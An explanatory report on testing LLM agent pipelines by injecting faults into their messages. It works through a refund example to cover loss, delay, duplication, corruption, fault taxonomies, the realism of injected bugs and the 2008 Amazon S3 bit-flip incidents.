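# Testing LLM agent pipelines by injecting faults into the messages between their parts

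## Faults, errors and failures, and the messages of an agent pipeline

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults into a computer system to observe how it responds. It comes from dependability engineering, the branch of computing concerned with whether people can justifiably trust a system to deliver its service. Engineers have used it since the 1980s on machines such as avionics computers and railway signalling systems. The parts of these machines that handle faults seldom run in ordinary operation, so waiting for a real fault is a slow way to find out whether they work.

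Researchers now apply the same method to agent pipelines. An agent pipeline is a group of components that complete a task by passing messages to one another. Some components are agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM) to read incoming text and decide what to do next. Others are ordinary tools, such as a database. A message can go missing, arrive late, arrive twice or have the wrong content. A fault-injection test deliberately causes one of these problems and tracks its effects to the end of the task.

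### The messages of a refund

For example, a shop might use a pipeline to handle refunds. A customer has returned an order that cost 250 dollars. A planner agent asks a worker agent to handle the refund, the worker reads the order database, a verifier agent checks the worker's evidence, and a decision agent pays the refund. This process takes six messages, the fourth of which contains `{"amount": 250}`.

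| | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Worker | "Refund order 1182 if the goods came back undamaged" |
| 2 | Worker | Order database | A call to look up order 1182 |
| 3 | Order database | Worker | The order record, with price and return status |
| 4 | Worker | Verifier | `{"amount": 250}`, with the supporting record |
| 5 | Verifier | Decision agent | Approval, with the checked evidence |
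| 6 | Decision agent | Payment service | A call to pay the customer |

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the messages inside such pipelines into action requests, observations and evidence handoffs. Action requests (messages 1, 2 and 6) carry instructions or tool calls that later work depends on; message 6 is the one that moves money. Observations (message 3) return a tool's results. Evidence handoffs (messages 4 and 5) pass results and their support to an agent that verifies or decides. Zhou and colleagues inject no faults into the initial dispatch, which hands the task to the pipeline, because disrupting it can prevent the agents from starting to work together.

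A message also contains more than its visible content. Zhou and colleagues model each message as a record of ten items: an identifier, the sender, the receiver, the task, the session, the round, the payload, the schema, the version and the time. The amount of 250 is in the payload. If the payload is right but the task field points to another customer's order, the shop still pays the wrong person.

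Tool calls and their results increasingly travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) describe MCP as a vendor-neutral, structured client-server interface in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Agent-to-Agent (A2A) is a protocol for messages between agents, which may run on different machines.

Messages 1 and 4 differ in format, which matters for testing. Message 4 has a fixed format, so a receiving program can check that the field `amount` exists and holds a number. Conventional distributed systems mostly exchange structured messages like this, and their protocols explicitly detect many communication errors. Message 1 is free text, which the worker has to interpret. If the sentence is cut off after "order 1182", it is still a complete, sensible instruction, but it has lost its condition, and a format check would not detect the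 loss. Even a fixed format offers only partial protection, since `{"amount": 2500}` passes the same check as `{"amount": 250}`.

### How one component's failure becomes the next one's fault

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge or suppose the cause to be.

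Suppose the order database stores prices in cents, and a rarely used conversion routine divides by 10 where it should divide by 100. That bug is a fault. It stays dormant until somebody looks up an order that uses the routine. The fault then becomes active, and the database holds a price of 2,500 dollars in memory for an order that cost 250. The wrong number in memory is an error. The database has not failed yet, because none of its users has received the number. It fails when it sends the number to the worker, because the service it delivers is then incorrect.

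For the worker, the same event is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues write that when component B receives service from component A, the failure of A "appears as an external fault to B" and carries the error into B. The worker copies 2,500 into its working notes (an error) and then sends `{"amount": 2500}` to the verifier (a failure of the worker and a fault for the verifier). If nothing stops the error from spreading, the decision agent pays the customer ten times too much.

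Whether the wrong reply is an error or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It is a failure to an engineer who maintains the database, but to the shop, which sees only refunds, it is an error inside the pipeline, and the failure happens when the shop pays the refund.

Many errors never reach the outside and so cause no failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons. The first is the system's structure, especially its redundancy. This may be deliberate, as when a verifier looks up the payment record itself, or accidental, as when a planner happens to mention the price in its request. The second is the system's behaviour, since the faulty part of the state may go unused or a later step may overwrite it. An external fault does harm only where it meets a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets it in. In the refund pipeline, that could be a verifier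 whose instructions tell it to confirm that an amount is present but not to compare it with the order. Testers mostly hope to find vulnerabilities of this kind.

Failures also differ in form. In a content failure, the information delivered is wrong, and in a timing failure, it arrives too early or too late. A failure is signaled if some mechanism detects it and raises a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. In the older literature, a "silent failure" means that a component delivers nothing at all. Zhou and colleagues instead use the phrase for a run that continues with no immediate sign of trouble and fails in the end. The newer sense is the useful one for agent pipelines, and the closest term in the 2004 vocabulary is "unsignaled failure".

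### From chip pins to software

Early fault injectors worked on hardware. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues built MESSALINE, a tool that forced faults onto the pins of chips, and tried it on part of a computerised railway interlocking system and on a distributed communication system (*Fault injection for dependability validation*, 1990). Other groups bombarded chips with heavy ions or placed them in electromagnetic fields. These methods produce real physical faults, but they are awkward to use. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer note in their 1997 survey, *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, that a probe can damage the device with too much current and that an experimenter cannot control exactly when an ion leaves its source.

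*Software-implemented fault injection* uses software to deliberately introduce faults into a running system, such as by flipping bits in memory or altering data passing between components. It needs no expensive hardware, and it can target applications and operating systems, which are hard to reach with physical methods. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, add that it makes experiments easier to control and repeat.

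A software injector usually reproduces the consequence of a fault, not its cause. For example, an injector that changes 250 to 2500 in message 4 reproduces what the verifier would receive if the conversion routine had a bug, the worker's model had made a slip, or something else had gone wrong upstream. The fault-error-failure chain justifies this shortcut because all these causes reach the verifier as the same external fault. Iannillo and colleagues inject faults at the interface between agent and tool server because experiments there are more controlled and more efficient than experiments inside the server. Tests that reproduce only the consequence of a fault do not measure how often each cause occurs.

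(A neighbouring field has a confusingly similar name. "Software fault injection", the subject of a survey by Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira (2016), in *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection*, means injecting software faults, that is, bugs.)

Hsueh and colleagues also list the weaknesses of the software approach. It cannot inject faults where software has no access, its timing is coarse, and the added code may disturb the system under test. Only the last weakness matters much for an agent pipeline, because the messages already pass through software and agents that take seconds to respond do not need microsecond timing. An injector that adds a delay or reformats a message, even when it is supposed to do nothing, could change how an agent behaves.

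### Faults, activations, readouts and measures

The 1990 work of Arlat and colleagues also gave the field its usual way of describing an injection test, whatever the means of injection. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, restate and extend it. A test has four parts, known by their initials as FARM:

- F, the faults to inject. For the refund pipeline, one member of F might be "multiply the amount in message 4 by ten".
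- A, the activations, meaning the data that set the system to work and so bring the injected faults into play. Here these are the refund requests that the pipeline handles during the test. An amount fault has no effect on a request that the worker rejects before it writes any amount down.
- R, the readouts, or what the experimenter records in each run: the message before and after the change, the verifier's reply, the sum paid.
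- M, the measures that the experimenter computes from all the rest, such as the share of wrong amounts that the verifier catches.

Faults (F) and activations (A) are the inputs of the test, and readouts and measures are its outputs. Each experiment combines one fault, one activation and the resulting readouts, and a test consists of many experiments. Arlat notes in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability* that the later literature on dependability benchmarks calls F the *faultload* and A the *workload*. To keep bias low, the 1993 paper recommends statistically sampling both from the faults and activity that the system would meet in use.

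Readouts become measures by way of yes-or-no statements about each run: the fault became active, the system signalled an error, the system delivered proper service. The central measure is *coverage*, the probability that the system copes with a fault once the fault is there. Let T be the moment at which the desired statement, say "the verifier has objected", becomes true. Coverage as a function of time is then

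C(t) = Pr(T ≤ t).

If an experimenter makes n runs and the verifier has objected by time t in N(t) of them, the estimate of C(t) is N(t)/n. With 200 runs, each watched for 60 seconds, and objections in 150 of them, estimated coverage is 0.75. C(t) may never reach 1, because the verifier may miss some faults no matter how long the experimenter waits. The estimate also tends to understate eventual coverage, because it leaves out objections raised after 60 seconds.

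Coverage is a conditional quantity, and that limits what a test can establish by itself. Arlat sketches the dependability of a system as roughly

1 − Pr(fault) × Pr(error given fault) × Pr(failure given error).

An injector forces the first probability to one, so the experiment gives information about the other two, and the first has to come from records of real operation. If wrong amounts turned up in one refund in 10,000, and a quarter of them led to a wrong payment, the shop would make one wrong payment in 40,000 refunds. An engineer needs the first probability to predict how often the pipeline will fail, but not to find and repair weak spots.

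### Accidents and attacks

Faults can be accidental or malicious. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault, meaning one that somebody introduces to cause harm. This report deals with accidental faults. Iannillo and colleagues make the same distinction for their experiments and give typical examples of accidental faults, such as misconfiguration, temporary unavailability, malformed outputs and schema drift (a tool's data format changes while its callers still expect the old one).

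An accident and an attack can alter a message in the same way. For example, a conversion bug and a fraudster can both turn 250 into 2500. But accidental faults occur as often as their underlying causes do, whereas an attacker looks for the message that does the most damage and tries again when an attempt fails. A pipeline that withstands nearly all accidental faults may still be compromised by the first competent attacker, so a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other.

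### Two difficulties that older systems mostly lacked

The outputs of an agent pipeline vary even when no fault is injected. Two fault-free runs of the refund pipeline may word the evidence differently, or look up the order once in one run and twice in the other. Fixing the injector's random seed does not remove this variation. Iannillo and colleagues fixed it and still could not reproduce whole runs exactly, partly because the process that serves the model is itself random. Classical practice assumes that identical inputs give identical outputs. This held in the 2003 experiments by Arlat and colleagues, so they could run the computer under test beside a fault-free "golden" one and treat any discrepancy between the two computers' messages as a failure. In an agent pipeline, a difference between a faulted run and a fault-free one does not prove that the fault caused it, so the experimenter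 needs repeated *clean runs*, which pass through the same instrumentation with no fault introduced.

The other difficulty is that a wrong message can look right. A lost message tends to leave a trace, such as a timeout or an agent with nothing to work on, but `{"amount": 205}` leaves none. It parses, it has the expected field, and 205 dollars is an ordinary sum for a refund. To catch the error, a verifier needs the order record as well as the number, and it has to compare them.

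## Choosing the faults: loss, delay, duplication and corruption

A tester first has to choose which faults to inject into the refund pipeline, and can start from a standard list used by distributed systems engineers. A message can fail to arrive (omission), or it can arrive at the wrong time (timing), with the wrong content, more than once (duplication) or out of order (reordering). A component can also misbehave in any way at all, which engineers call an arbitrary failure.

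Safety standards for industrial machines divide these faults into finer categories and give a defence against each. The OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures* takes eight communication errors from the standard IEC 61784-3: corruption, repetition, wrong sequence, loss, delay, insertion of a message that no legitimate sender sent, masquerade (a message that passes for one from another source) and wrong addressing. Four measures detect all eight. A running number reveals gaps and repeats, a timeout detects late messages, an identifier shows who sent the message, and a checksum reveals altered data. The receiver discards any message that fails a check.

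All four measures check how a message was delivered. If the worker writes `{"amount": 2500}` for a 250-dollar order, the message still has the right sequence number, arrives on time from the right sender and matches its checksum. An agent pipeline can therefore have all the classical defences and still need tests for wrong content.

### What the early injectors could do to a message

Three early message injectors came from the University of Michigan, including two for HARTS, its experimental real-time system. Rosenberg and Shin's *Software Fault Injection and its Application in Distributed Systems* (1993) described a tool that could lose, alter or delay messages. Two years later, Han, Shin and Rosenberg's *DOCTOR* presented a larger toolset that could also duplicate them.

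DOCTOR's options still make a useful checklist. A user could lose the outgoing messages on a link, the incoming ones or both, at random or throughout a chosen period. Delays could be fixed or follow a probability distribution. DOCTOR could corrupt a message's body or header by changing one bit, two bits that compensate for each other or a longer burst. Users could also combine these faults, or make them depend on a message's contents or on earlier messages, to produce arbitrary failures.

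DOCTOR also let the user set a fault's *persistence*. A transient fault occurs once, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault stays. A pipeline whose agents retry can pass a test with a transient fault and still fail one with a permanent fault. If the worker's database lookup (message 2) is lost once, a second attempt can replace it. If every lookup is lost, the worker has to find the price elsewhere, stop, or make something up.

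The third tool, ORCHESTRA, ran scripts on messages as they passed. A script could delay, drop, reorder, duplicate or modify messages, and send new ones to probe the participants. In *Testing of fault-tolerant and real-time distributed systems via protocol fault injection*, Dawson, Jahanian and colleagues (1996) used it on an audio-conferencing application and on a group membership service, which tracks which computers currently belong to a group.

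Dawson, Jahanian and Mitton (1996), in *ORCHESTRA*, put less emphasis on statistical measures, such as the coverage estimates in the previous section, and more on finding specific problems in a protocol or its implementation. A team looking for weak spots can likewise choose awkward cases by hand, such as losing only the message that corrects an earlier amount, instead of sampling faults as they occur in use.

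### Loss and delay

Suppose message 4, the worker's evidence, never reaches the verifier. The worker may have failed to send it, the network may have lost it, or the verifier's software may have failed to process it. These cases can be impossible to tell apart, as Blanton (2026) notes in a university course on distributed systems. What happens next depends on the *runtime*, the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them. It may wait, report an error, or call the verifier with an empty space where the evidence should be. If it calls the verifier, the model might ask for the evidence or approve the refund without it.

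Delay is harder to reason about because a model acts in turns. The runtime collects the input, calls the model, and passes on the output. The model does not run between calls, so it cannot measure the wait. Unless a message includes a timestamp or the runtime adds the time, the worker reads the same text after 15 seconds as it would have after one second.

A late order record (message 3) can therefore affect the worker in different ways:

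- The runtime waits, and the record arrives. The worker carries on as usual, and only the customer might notice that the refund took longer.
- The runtime stops waiting after, say, ten seconds and gives the worker an error message. The delay has become a timeout. The worker may try again, and the original reply may still turn up later, when nobody expects it.
- The record arrives before the deadline, but the facts have changed in the meantime. An employee has just paid the refund by hand, while the record still lists it as outstanding.

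The railway standard EN 50159 treats the last case as the core of a delay fault. Railway News' *European Rail Safety* explains that, under the standard, a delayed message is one that arrives so late that its information is no longer valid or safe to act on. This case is also the worst of the three for the refund pipeline, because the worker receives a well-formed record and no warning, and the customer may get the money twice.

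A delay can be hard to find in the recorded timings, even for a tester who knows about it. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added about 15 seconds to selected exchanges in five agent applications. Delaying a tool's reply lengthened the recorded call by a median of 15.0 seconds, but when they delayed an exchange between agents, the result ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer, depending on the application. The recorded time of an exchange between agents includes the receiving agent's own work, which varies enough from run to run to hide the delay.

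### Duplicates and messages out of order

The harm from a duplicate depends on the operation the message triggers. If the database receives message 2 twice, it looks up the order twice, which does no harm. If the payment service receives message 6 twice, it may refund the customer twice, for a total of 500 dollars. Engineers call an operation *idempotent* if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Lookups are usually idempotent, but payments are idempotent only if someone has made them so, for example by giving each refund a number and having the payment service reject any number it has already seen.

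Language models complicate this defence. A conventional program that retries a request normally sends the same bytes again. But if the runtime retries by rerunning the worker's whole turn, the model writes a new message, perhaps with different wording and a new identifier. A filter that looks for identical copies would then let both messages through.

Agents can also multiply messages in ways that have no close counterpart on a network cable. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects a "message storm", in which one agent receives many copies of the same message, and a "message cycle", in which a message goes back to its sender and the agents start to repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues force an agent to make the same tool call at least three times. In a message cycle in the refund pipeline, the planner might receive its own instruction and issue it again.

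For reordering, suppose the worker sends the verifier an amount of 250 dollars, then notices that the customer used a 50-dollar voucher and sends a correction to 200. If the messages arrive in reverse order, the verifier reads 250 last. Both amounts are plausible, so a verifier that relies on arrival order would take 250 as the correction. A version number in each message would identify the real correction, as long as the runtime or the agent checks it.

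A related fault is the *stale replay*, in which the receiver gets an old message again and accepts it as new. The worker might receive last week's record of order 1182, from before the customer returned the goods, and refuse a refund that is now due.

### Wrong content, wrong recipient and arbitrary behaviour

Content faults range from the obvious to the nearly invisible. Jia and colleagues inject the two extremes as separate faults in an agent's tool calls. The first breaks the format, for instance by leaving out a bracket or a required field, and the call fails as soon as a program tries to parse or validate it. The second keeps the format and data types intact but changes the values, for instance by swapping the coordinates of a location. In the refund pipeline, `{"amount": 250` without its closing bracket is a fault of the first kind, and `{"amount": 2500}` is a *plausible fault*, meaning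 that the message is well formed and believable but wrong.

Bit-level injection like DOCTOR's is not well suited to producing plausible faults. Flipping bits changes existing characters but cannot add one, so it cannot turn 250 into 2500. A tester needs a rule that edits the field, or a second language model that rewrites the text. Jia and colleagues use such a model for faults that require understanding the content, such as replacing a verified fact with a believable false one or deleting the word "likely".

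A message's content can also be incomplete. If message 4 arrives with the amount but without the supporting order record, the fault could be classed as an omission, but the verifier still receives what looks like an ordinary message. A program that requires the record would reject the message, while a model might reject it or might accept the amount without the record.

A message with correct content can still go to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues redirect tasks to the wrong agent and tool calls to the wrong tool. They made sure the substitute tool behaved differently from the intended one, since otherwise the fault would have had no effect. If the worker's lookup goes to a database of current list prices, it might return $300 for an item the customer bought for $250, and the reply would look normal. A wrong order number in the task field can do similar harm.

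The arbitrary, or *Byzantine*, class covers all other faults, in particular those where a component behaves differently towards different recipients. Suppose the worker reports 250 to the verifier and 2,500 to the decision agent. Both messages are believable, and the verifier is right to approve the number it received. An agent that writes a fresh summary for each recipient can produce this fault by accident. Testers can inject it by altering only one recipient's copy of a message.

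### From the source of a disturbance to the outcome of the task

The same refund can fail because of a damaged cable, an impatient timeout setting or a mix-up in the runtime, and the classical list does not separate these causes from what the agents experience. Zhou and colleagues built a taxonomy that does. It follows a communication fault through four stages:

1. The *source* is where the disturbance begins, such as a network link that drops packets, the small units in which a network carries data.
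2. The *symptom* is what the receiving agent or its software can observe. Here, the order record misses its deadline.
3. The *consequence* is a change in how the pipeline works. The worker gives up and tells the verifier that no record exists.
4. The *outcome* is the success or failure of the task. The shop refuses a refund that it owes.

Zhou and colleagues extracted 57 descriptions of faults and effects from 31 communication standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies, then merged them into 43 candidate concepts. Two researchers independently coded each candidate by source, symptom and consequence. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.79 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A third researcher settled the disagreements, which left 29 categories: 20 families of sources, 7 families of symptoms and 2 groups of consequences.

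The 20 source families are divided equally among the physical, data-link, network and transport layers of a conventional network. They include electrical interference, clock drift, failed address lookups and connections that break before all the content arrives. A symptom can also originate above these layers, in the runtime, for example when the runtime attaches a reply to the wrong session.

Four of the symptom families closely match the classical classes: late, missing, repeated, and out-of-order or stale messages. The other three cover different kinds of wrong content. In the first, the message cannot be parsed or lacks something required. In the second, it breaks the agreed structure, such as by having text where a number should be. In the third, it can still be processed, but its meaning has changed or it has become attached to the wrong task.

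Consequences are either system-level, such as a failed delegation or repeated work, or semantic, such as a plan that loses one of its conditions. Zhou and colleagues record a semantic consequence only if a later agent accepts or uses the altered information. If a verifier receives the altered value 2,500 and rejects it, they count a symptom but no semantic consequence. They also judge the outcome separately, because a pipeline can go wrong internally and still complete its task.

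The taxonomy comes from documents, so it is good evidence of what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. It also leaves out errors that begin in a model's reasoning, even though the next agent receives them as the same kind of external fault.

### What network faults looked like to the agents

Zhou and colleagues then tested the link between sources and symptoms. They injected faults into the lower layers in 3,600 runs, added 180 clean runs, and recorded what reached the agents. In 36.0% of the faulted runs, they found none of the symptoms they were tracking.

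One source could also produce different symptoms. A fixed delay led to a late delivery in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in the other 41.7%. Jitter, a delay that varies from packet to packet, led to each equally often. Timeouts also followed packet loss, temporary network partitions, oversized packets, broken connections and stalled data flow, so an engineer cannot tell what caused a timeout from the timeout alone.

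The results for corruption and duplication are the most useful for choosing faults. Corrupting packets never led an agent to accept corrupt content, and mostly produced no symptom. Duplicating packets never produced a duplicated request. This is because ordinary network software handles both faults. The receiving computer uses a checksum to detect and discard a damaged packet, and the sender transmits it again, so the message arrives intact, though perhaps a little late. The receiver also uses packets' sequence numbers to detect and drop second copies.

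Retries consistently produced duplicates. When a program stops waiting for an answer and repeats its request, the network treats the repeat as a new request and delivers it. In the refund pipeline, the payment service might pay the customer but reply too slowly, so the decision agent's software would send the payment call again. The customer would then be paid twice, even though the network had worked correctly.

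The exact percentages should not be carried over to another pipeline. A shorter deadline would turn more of the late deliveries into timeouts, and the 36.0% depends on which sources Zhou and colleagues disturbed and how severely. The findings on corruption and duplication probably apply more widely, since checksums and sequence numbers are standard, although the taxonomy itself allows for damaged data that escapes detection.

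### Choosing by what the receiver sees

Testers should choose faults by what reaches the receiver, and use network-level injection to test the transport. If a shop corrupts 100 packets to find out how its verifier handles wrong amounts, the checksum will probably reject them all before they reach the verifier. The shop should change the amount in message 4 directly.

Rosenberg and Shin had made much the same case in 1993. They pointed out that designers often build a mechanism to tolerate a certain kind of failure, such as missing messages in a broadcast protocol, regardless of its cause.

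Network-level injection is still the right choice for some questions, such as whether the deadline on a database call is too short for a slow connection, or whether the retry settings produce double payments. It also reproduces faults that occur together. A broken link can stop the lookup, the retry and the call to a backup database at once. Dropping a single message leaves the other routes open, so the test may make the pipeline look more reliable than it is.

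Once the tester has chosen a symptom, a *fault operator* makes it precise. This is a rule that turns a normal message or delivery into a faulty one. Zhou and colleagues write it as

φ(m, S) → (m′, S′),

where m is the message and S is the relevant state of the runtime and the workflow, such as the queue of messages awaiting delivery. An operator that multiplies the amount by ten changes m and leaves S alone. One that delays delivery by 15 seconds does the reverse: the message stays the same and waits longer in the queue. A complete description of a fault also names the message it affects and its persistence, as in "multiply the amount in message 4 by ten, once".

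It helps to decide in advance what trace each fault should leave, because many signals appear only when a faulted run is compared with a clean one. Zhang and colleagues compared every faulted run with a clean run of the same input. A failed tool leaves an explicit error in the faulted run's record, but a corrupted tool reply or a misdirected task may be noticeable only in the comparison. When they asked language models to identify the type of fault from the record of a single faulted run, DeepSeek-v4-pro, the frontier model they tested, was right in 24.8% of cases. A tester who knows which fault was injected has a much easier job and can look for the following signals.

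| Fault class | Form in the refund pipeline | Signal it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The worker's evidence never reaches the verifier | A message sent but not received; often a timeout or an agent with no input |
| Timing, within the deadline | The order record arrives after a long wait | A longer duration, which normal variation may hide; nothing in the text |
| Timing, past the deadline | The worker receives an error in place of the order record | An explicit timeout error |
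| Duplication | The payment service receives the same call twice | Two calls for one refund, possibly with different wording |
| Reordering or stale replay | A correction arrives before the amount it corrects, or an old order record returns | Times or version numbers out of sequence, if the messages include them |
| Content, malformed | The amount arrives without its closing bracket | A parsing or validation error |
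| Content, incomplete | The amount arrives without the supporting record | A missing field, if the receiver checks for it; often nothing in free text |
| Content, plausible but wrong | The amount reads 2500 where it should read 250 | No error; a mismatch with the order record |
| Misrouting | The price lookup goes to the wrong database | A different recipient from the one in the clean run |
| Arbitrary | The verifier receives 250 and the decision agent 2500 | Two believable messages that disagree when someone compares them |

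## Making the faults realistic: bit flips and the mix of faults

A test can be misleading even if its fault classes are sensible. If the shop tests its refund pipeline against faults that never occur, or against common faults in the wrong proportions, a good score is weak evidence of how the pipeline will do in use. Engineers use the word *representativeness* for how closely injected faults resemble those that occur in use, in kind and in frequency. They have argued for decades about shortcuts, particularly putting artificial bugs into a program's code and flipping bits in its data.

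### Bugs that the tests would have caught

The bugs that reach users are the ones that developers' tests missed, so an injected bug that those tests catch at once is unrealistic. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013) applied this criterion to a leading injection technique, which imitates common programming mistakes by making small changes to code, such as removing an assignment. In more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, up to 72% of the injected bugs were unrepresentative because regression tests (which developers rerun after each change) consistently caught them.

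Natella's doctoral thesis gives the breakdown by system. It covers the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL, and RTEMS, an operating system for embedded computers. Natella ran about 76,000 faulty versions against 50 of each system's own tests, and counted a bug as unrepresentative if more than half of the tests detected it. The unrepresentative share was 14.57% for MySQL, 23.13% for PostgreSQL and 72.23% for RTEMS, so the headline figure comes from RTEMS alone, which is small and very thoroughly tested. The arbitrary cut-off at half hardly affects these shares, because most bugs made either fewer than 20% or more than 90% of the tests fail.

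Natella also checked that the remaining bugs were elusive by running a demanding database benchmark for half an hour on each of about 9,200 of the hardest to detect in MySQL. Only 2.44% of them caused a failure. A bug's location affected whether tests caught it, because some files and functions expose almost any mistake. The type of bug made no significant difference.

A tester can apply the same filter to message faults, within limits. Suppose the tester deletes the amount from message 4 on every request. If a bug in the shop's own worker did this, every test refund would fail and the developers would fix it before release, so the fault poorly represents bugs in the released worker. But tests before release can't catch later changes outside the shop's code. The supplier of the order database could remove the price field in an update, and the shop would discover this in live operation.

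### What a bug does to the data it returns

Testers of agent pipelines mostly alter messages rather than the code that produces them, so they need to know what a real bug does to a message. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) investigated this in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, using three widely used software libraries: SQLite (a database), Libxml2 (an XML parser) and Libbzip2 (a file compressor). They put 2,957 bugs into the libraries' code, one at a time, and compared the data that each library passed to the calling program with the data from a fault-free run. The "actual" errors came from artificial bugs of kinds common in the field, because such mature libraries have too few known real bugs.

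In 61.8% of the experiments, the bug changed neither the output nor the data handed over. When a bug did corrupt data, the median amount was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library. Fewer than 40% of the bugs kept the damage within eight bytes, the size of one memory word. Lanzaro and colleagues conclude that flipping single bits or bytes does not imitate software bugs. They also found that 75.2% of wrong return values came with corrupted data elsewhere. Injectors that change only the return value leave out this other corruption.

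In a larger follow-up, *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (2018), Natella, Winter and colleagues injected 10,287 bugs into components of ten programs and described the wrong values that resulted. Wrong integers were mostly special values such as 0, or values a modest distance from the correct one. Bit flips were infrequent. Lists tended to lose elements or contain some wrong ones, but seldom both. Many of the corruptions were silent. Among the runs in which a component corrupted its data or signalled an error, 45.8% had corruption and no signal, 38.2% had only a signal, and 16.0% had both.

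These percentages come from C and C++ programs, so testers shouldn't expect the same ones in messages between agents. But the tools behind an agent are ordinary programs, and a bug in one can still corrupt many values at once. Suppose a bug makes the order database return the wrong customer's order. The price, item, date and return status are then all wrong but consistent with one another. If a tester changes only the amount in message 4, the supporting record still has the correct price, so the verifier can catch the fault by comparing two numbers in the same message. With the database bug, those numbers would agree and the comparison would miss the fault. Passing the single-field test therefore doesn't show that the verifier would catch the database bug, and the shop should test both the changed amount and the wrong order.

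Something similar to the runs with both corruption and a signal can also happen in the pipeline. The payment service might pay the customer and then report an error. A tester who injects the error but blocks the payment won't find out whether the decision agent would pay the customer a second time.

### What checksums and encryption catch

Flipped bits don't imitate software bugs well, but hardware occasionally flips a bit, and the shop may want to know whether such a flip could reach an agent.

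A flip on the network rarely does, because packet checksums catch it, as they did in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues. Encryption adds a much stronger check. With TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, the sender computes a tag from the data and a secret key. If anything changes on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver closes the connection. A flip in an encrypted message 4 would therefore break the connection, and the message would be lost or delayed.

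Both checks protect a message only between the computer that adds them and the computer that verifies them. If a bit flips in the worker's memory before the software computes the checksum, the checksum matches the wrong number. A flip can also go undetected if it happens after the verifier's computer has checked and decrypted the message. Many services route traffic through a gateway or load balancer that decrypts each message and encrypts it again, and a bit can flip undetected between those two steps. When an MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent, the two often communicate through a local channel that has no checksum.

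Amazon's storage service S3 had a fault of the intermediate kind in June 2008. Data Center Knowledge reported that a single load balancer had corrupted files, affecting customers who verified their data with MD5 checksums (short digests computed from a file's contents). Tarsnap, a backup service, stored its data on S3. Its operator explained in *Amazon S3 data corruption* (2008) that such a fault could not have gone completely unnoticed at Tarsnap, because its software signs each archive cryptographically on the customer's side and a corrupted archive would fail to restore.

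The shop could protect message 4 in the same way: the worker's software would compute a checksum over the content, and the verifier's software would check it. This would detect corruption introduced by any intermediary, but not a wrong amount that the worker's model wrote itself.

### The S3 outage of July 2008

A month later, flipped bits took down S3 altogether, as the S3 team described in Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008). S3's servers used a gossip protocol, in which servers share information about the state of the system, such as which servers have failed. At 8:40 a.m. Pacific time, error rates began to climb in all the data centres. An hour later, the engineers worked out that the servers were having trouble communicating. Many were spending almost all their time gossiping, and so had too little left for customers' requests.

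The cause was a handful of messages, each with a single corrupted bit. In the team's words, "the message was still intelligible, but the system state information was incorrect". S3 used MD5 checksums to protect customers' files but not this internal information, so the servers accepted the wrong state and passed it on. Reducing the load did not help. The engineers had to stop all communication between servers, clear the system's state and start again. Service in the United States returned to normal at 4:58 p.m., more than eight hours after the trouble began.

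Afterwards Amazon added checksums to the state messages so that servers could log and reject corrupted ones. The account gives no location for the bit flips. If the bits flipped in a server's memory before the server added the checksum to the message, the checksum would not catch the corruption.

The corruption was brief, but its effects lasted because the servers stored the wrong state and repeated it. The same could happen in an agent pipeline with shared notes, where if 2,500 enters the worker's notes once, every later message that draws on them may repeat it. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* uses the outage to argue for putting less information into each message, since anything extra can carry corruption. That advice applies to agents that forward long working notes when the receiver needs only one number.

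Whether a flipped bit causes an obvious error or a believable wrong value depends on the format of the data. Poppy Linden (2008), in *Network Errors and Data Loss 2008-01*, describes saved files from the virtual world Second Life that arrived at full size but with flipped bits. The files were compressed, and unzipping them failed immediately.

### Flipping the bits of a refund

Message 4 is `{"amount": 250}`. A computer stores each character of this text as one byte, or eight bits. The digit 2 is 00110010. Flipping its last bit gives 00110011, which is the digit 3, so the amount becomes 350. Flipping its second bit instead gives 01110010, which is the letter r, and `r50` is not a number. The three digits have 24 bits in total, so there are 24 possible single-bit flips in the amount.

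| Digit hit | Flips that leave a valid message | Resulting amounts | Flips that a strict parser rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 350, 650 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 240, 270, 210 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 251, 252, 254, 258, 25 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | | 14 |

The last amount, 25, appears when the final digit turns into a space, which JSON allows before the closing brace. Most of the 14 rejected flips produce a letter, a punctuation mark or a byte that is not valid text. Another produces 050, which breaks JSON's rule against leading zeros, although a lenient parser may accept it as a number.

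If a random bit flips in one of the digits after the last checksum test, the chance of a well-formed wrong amount is thus 10 in 24, or about 42%. A simple business rule in the payment software against refunding more than the 250 dollars the customer paid would stop seven of the ten wrong amounts. The other three (240, 210 and 25) would pass, and the customer would receive too little.

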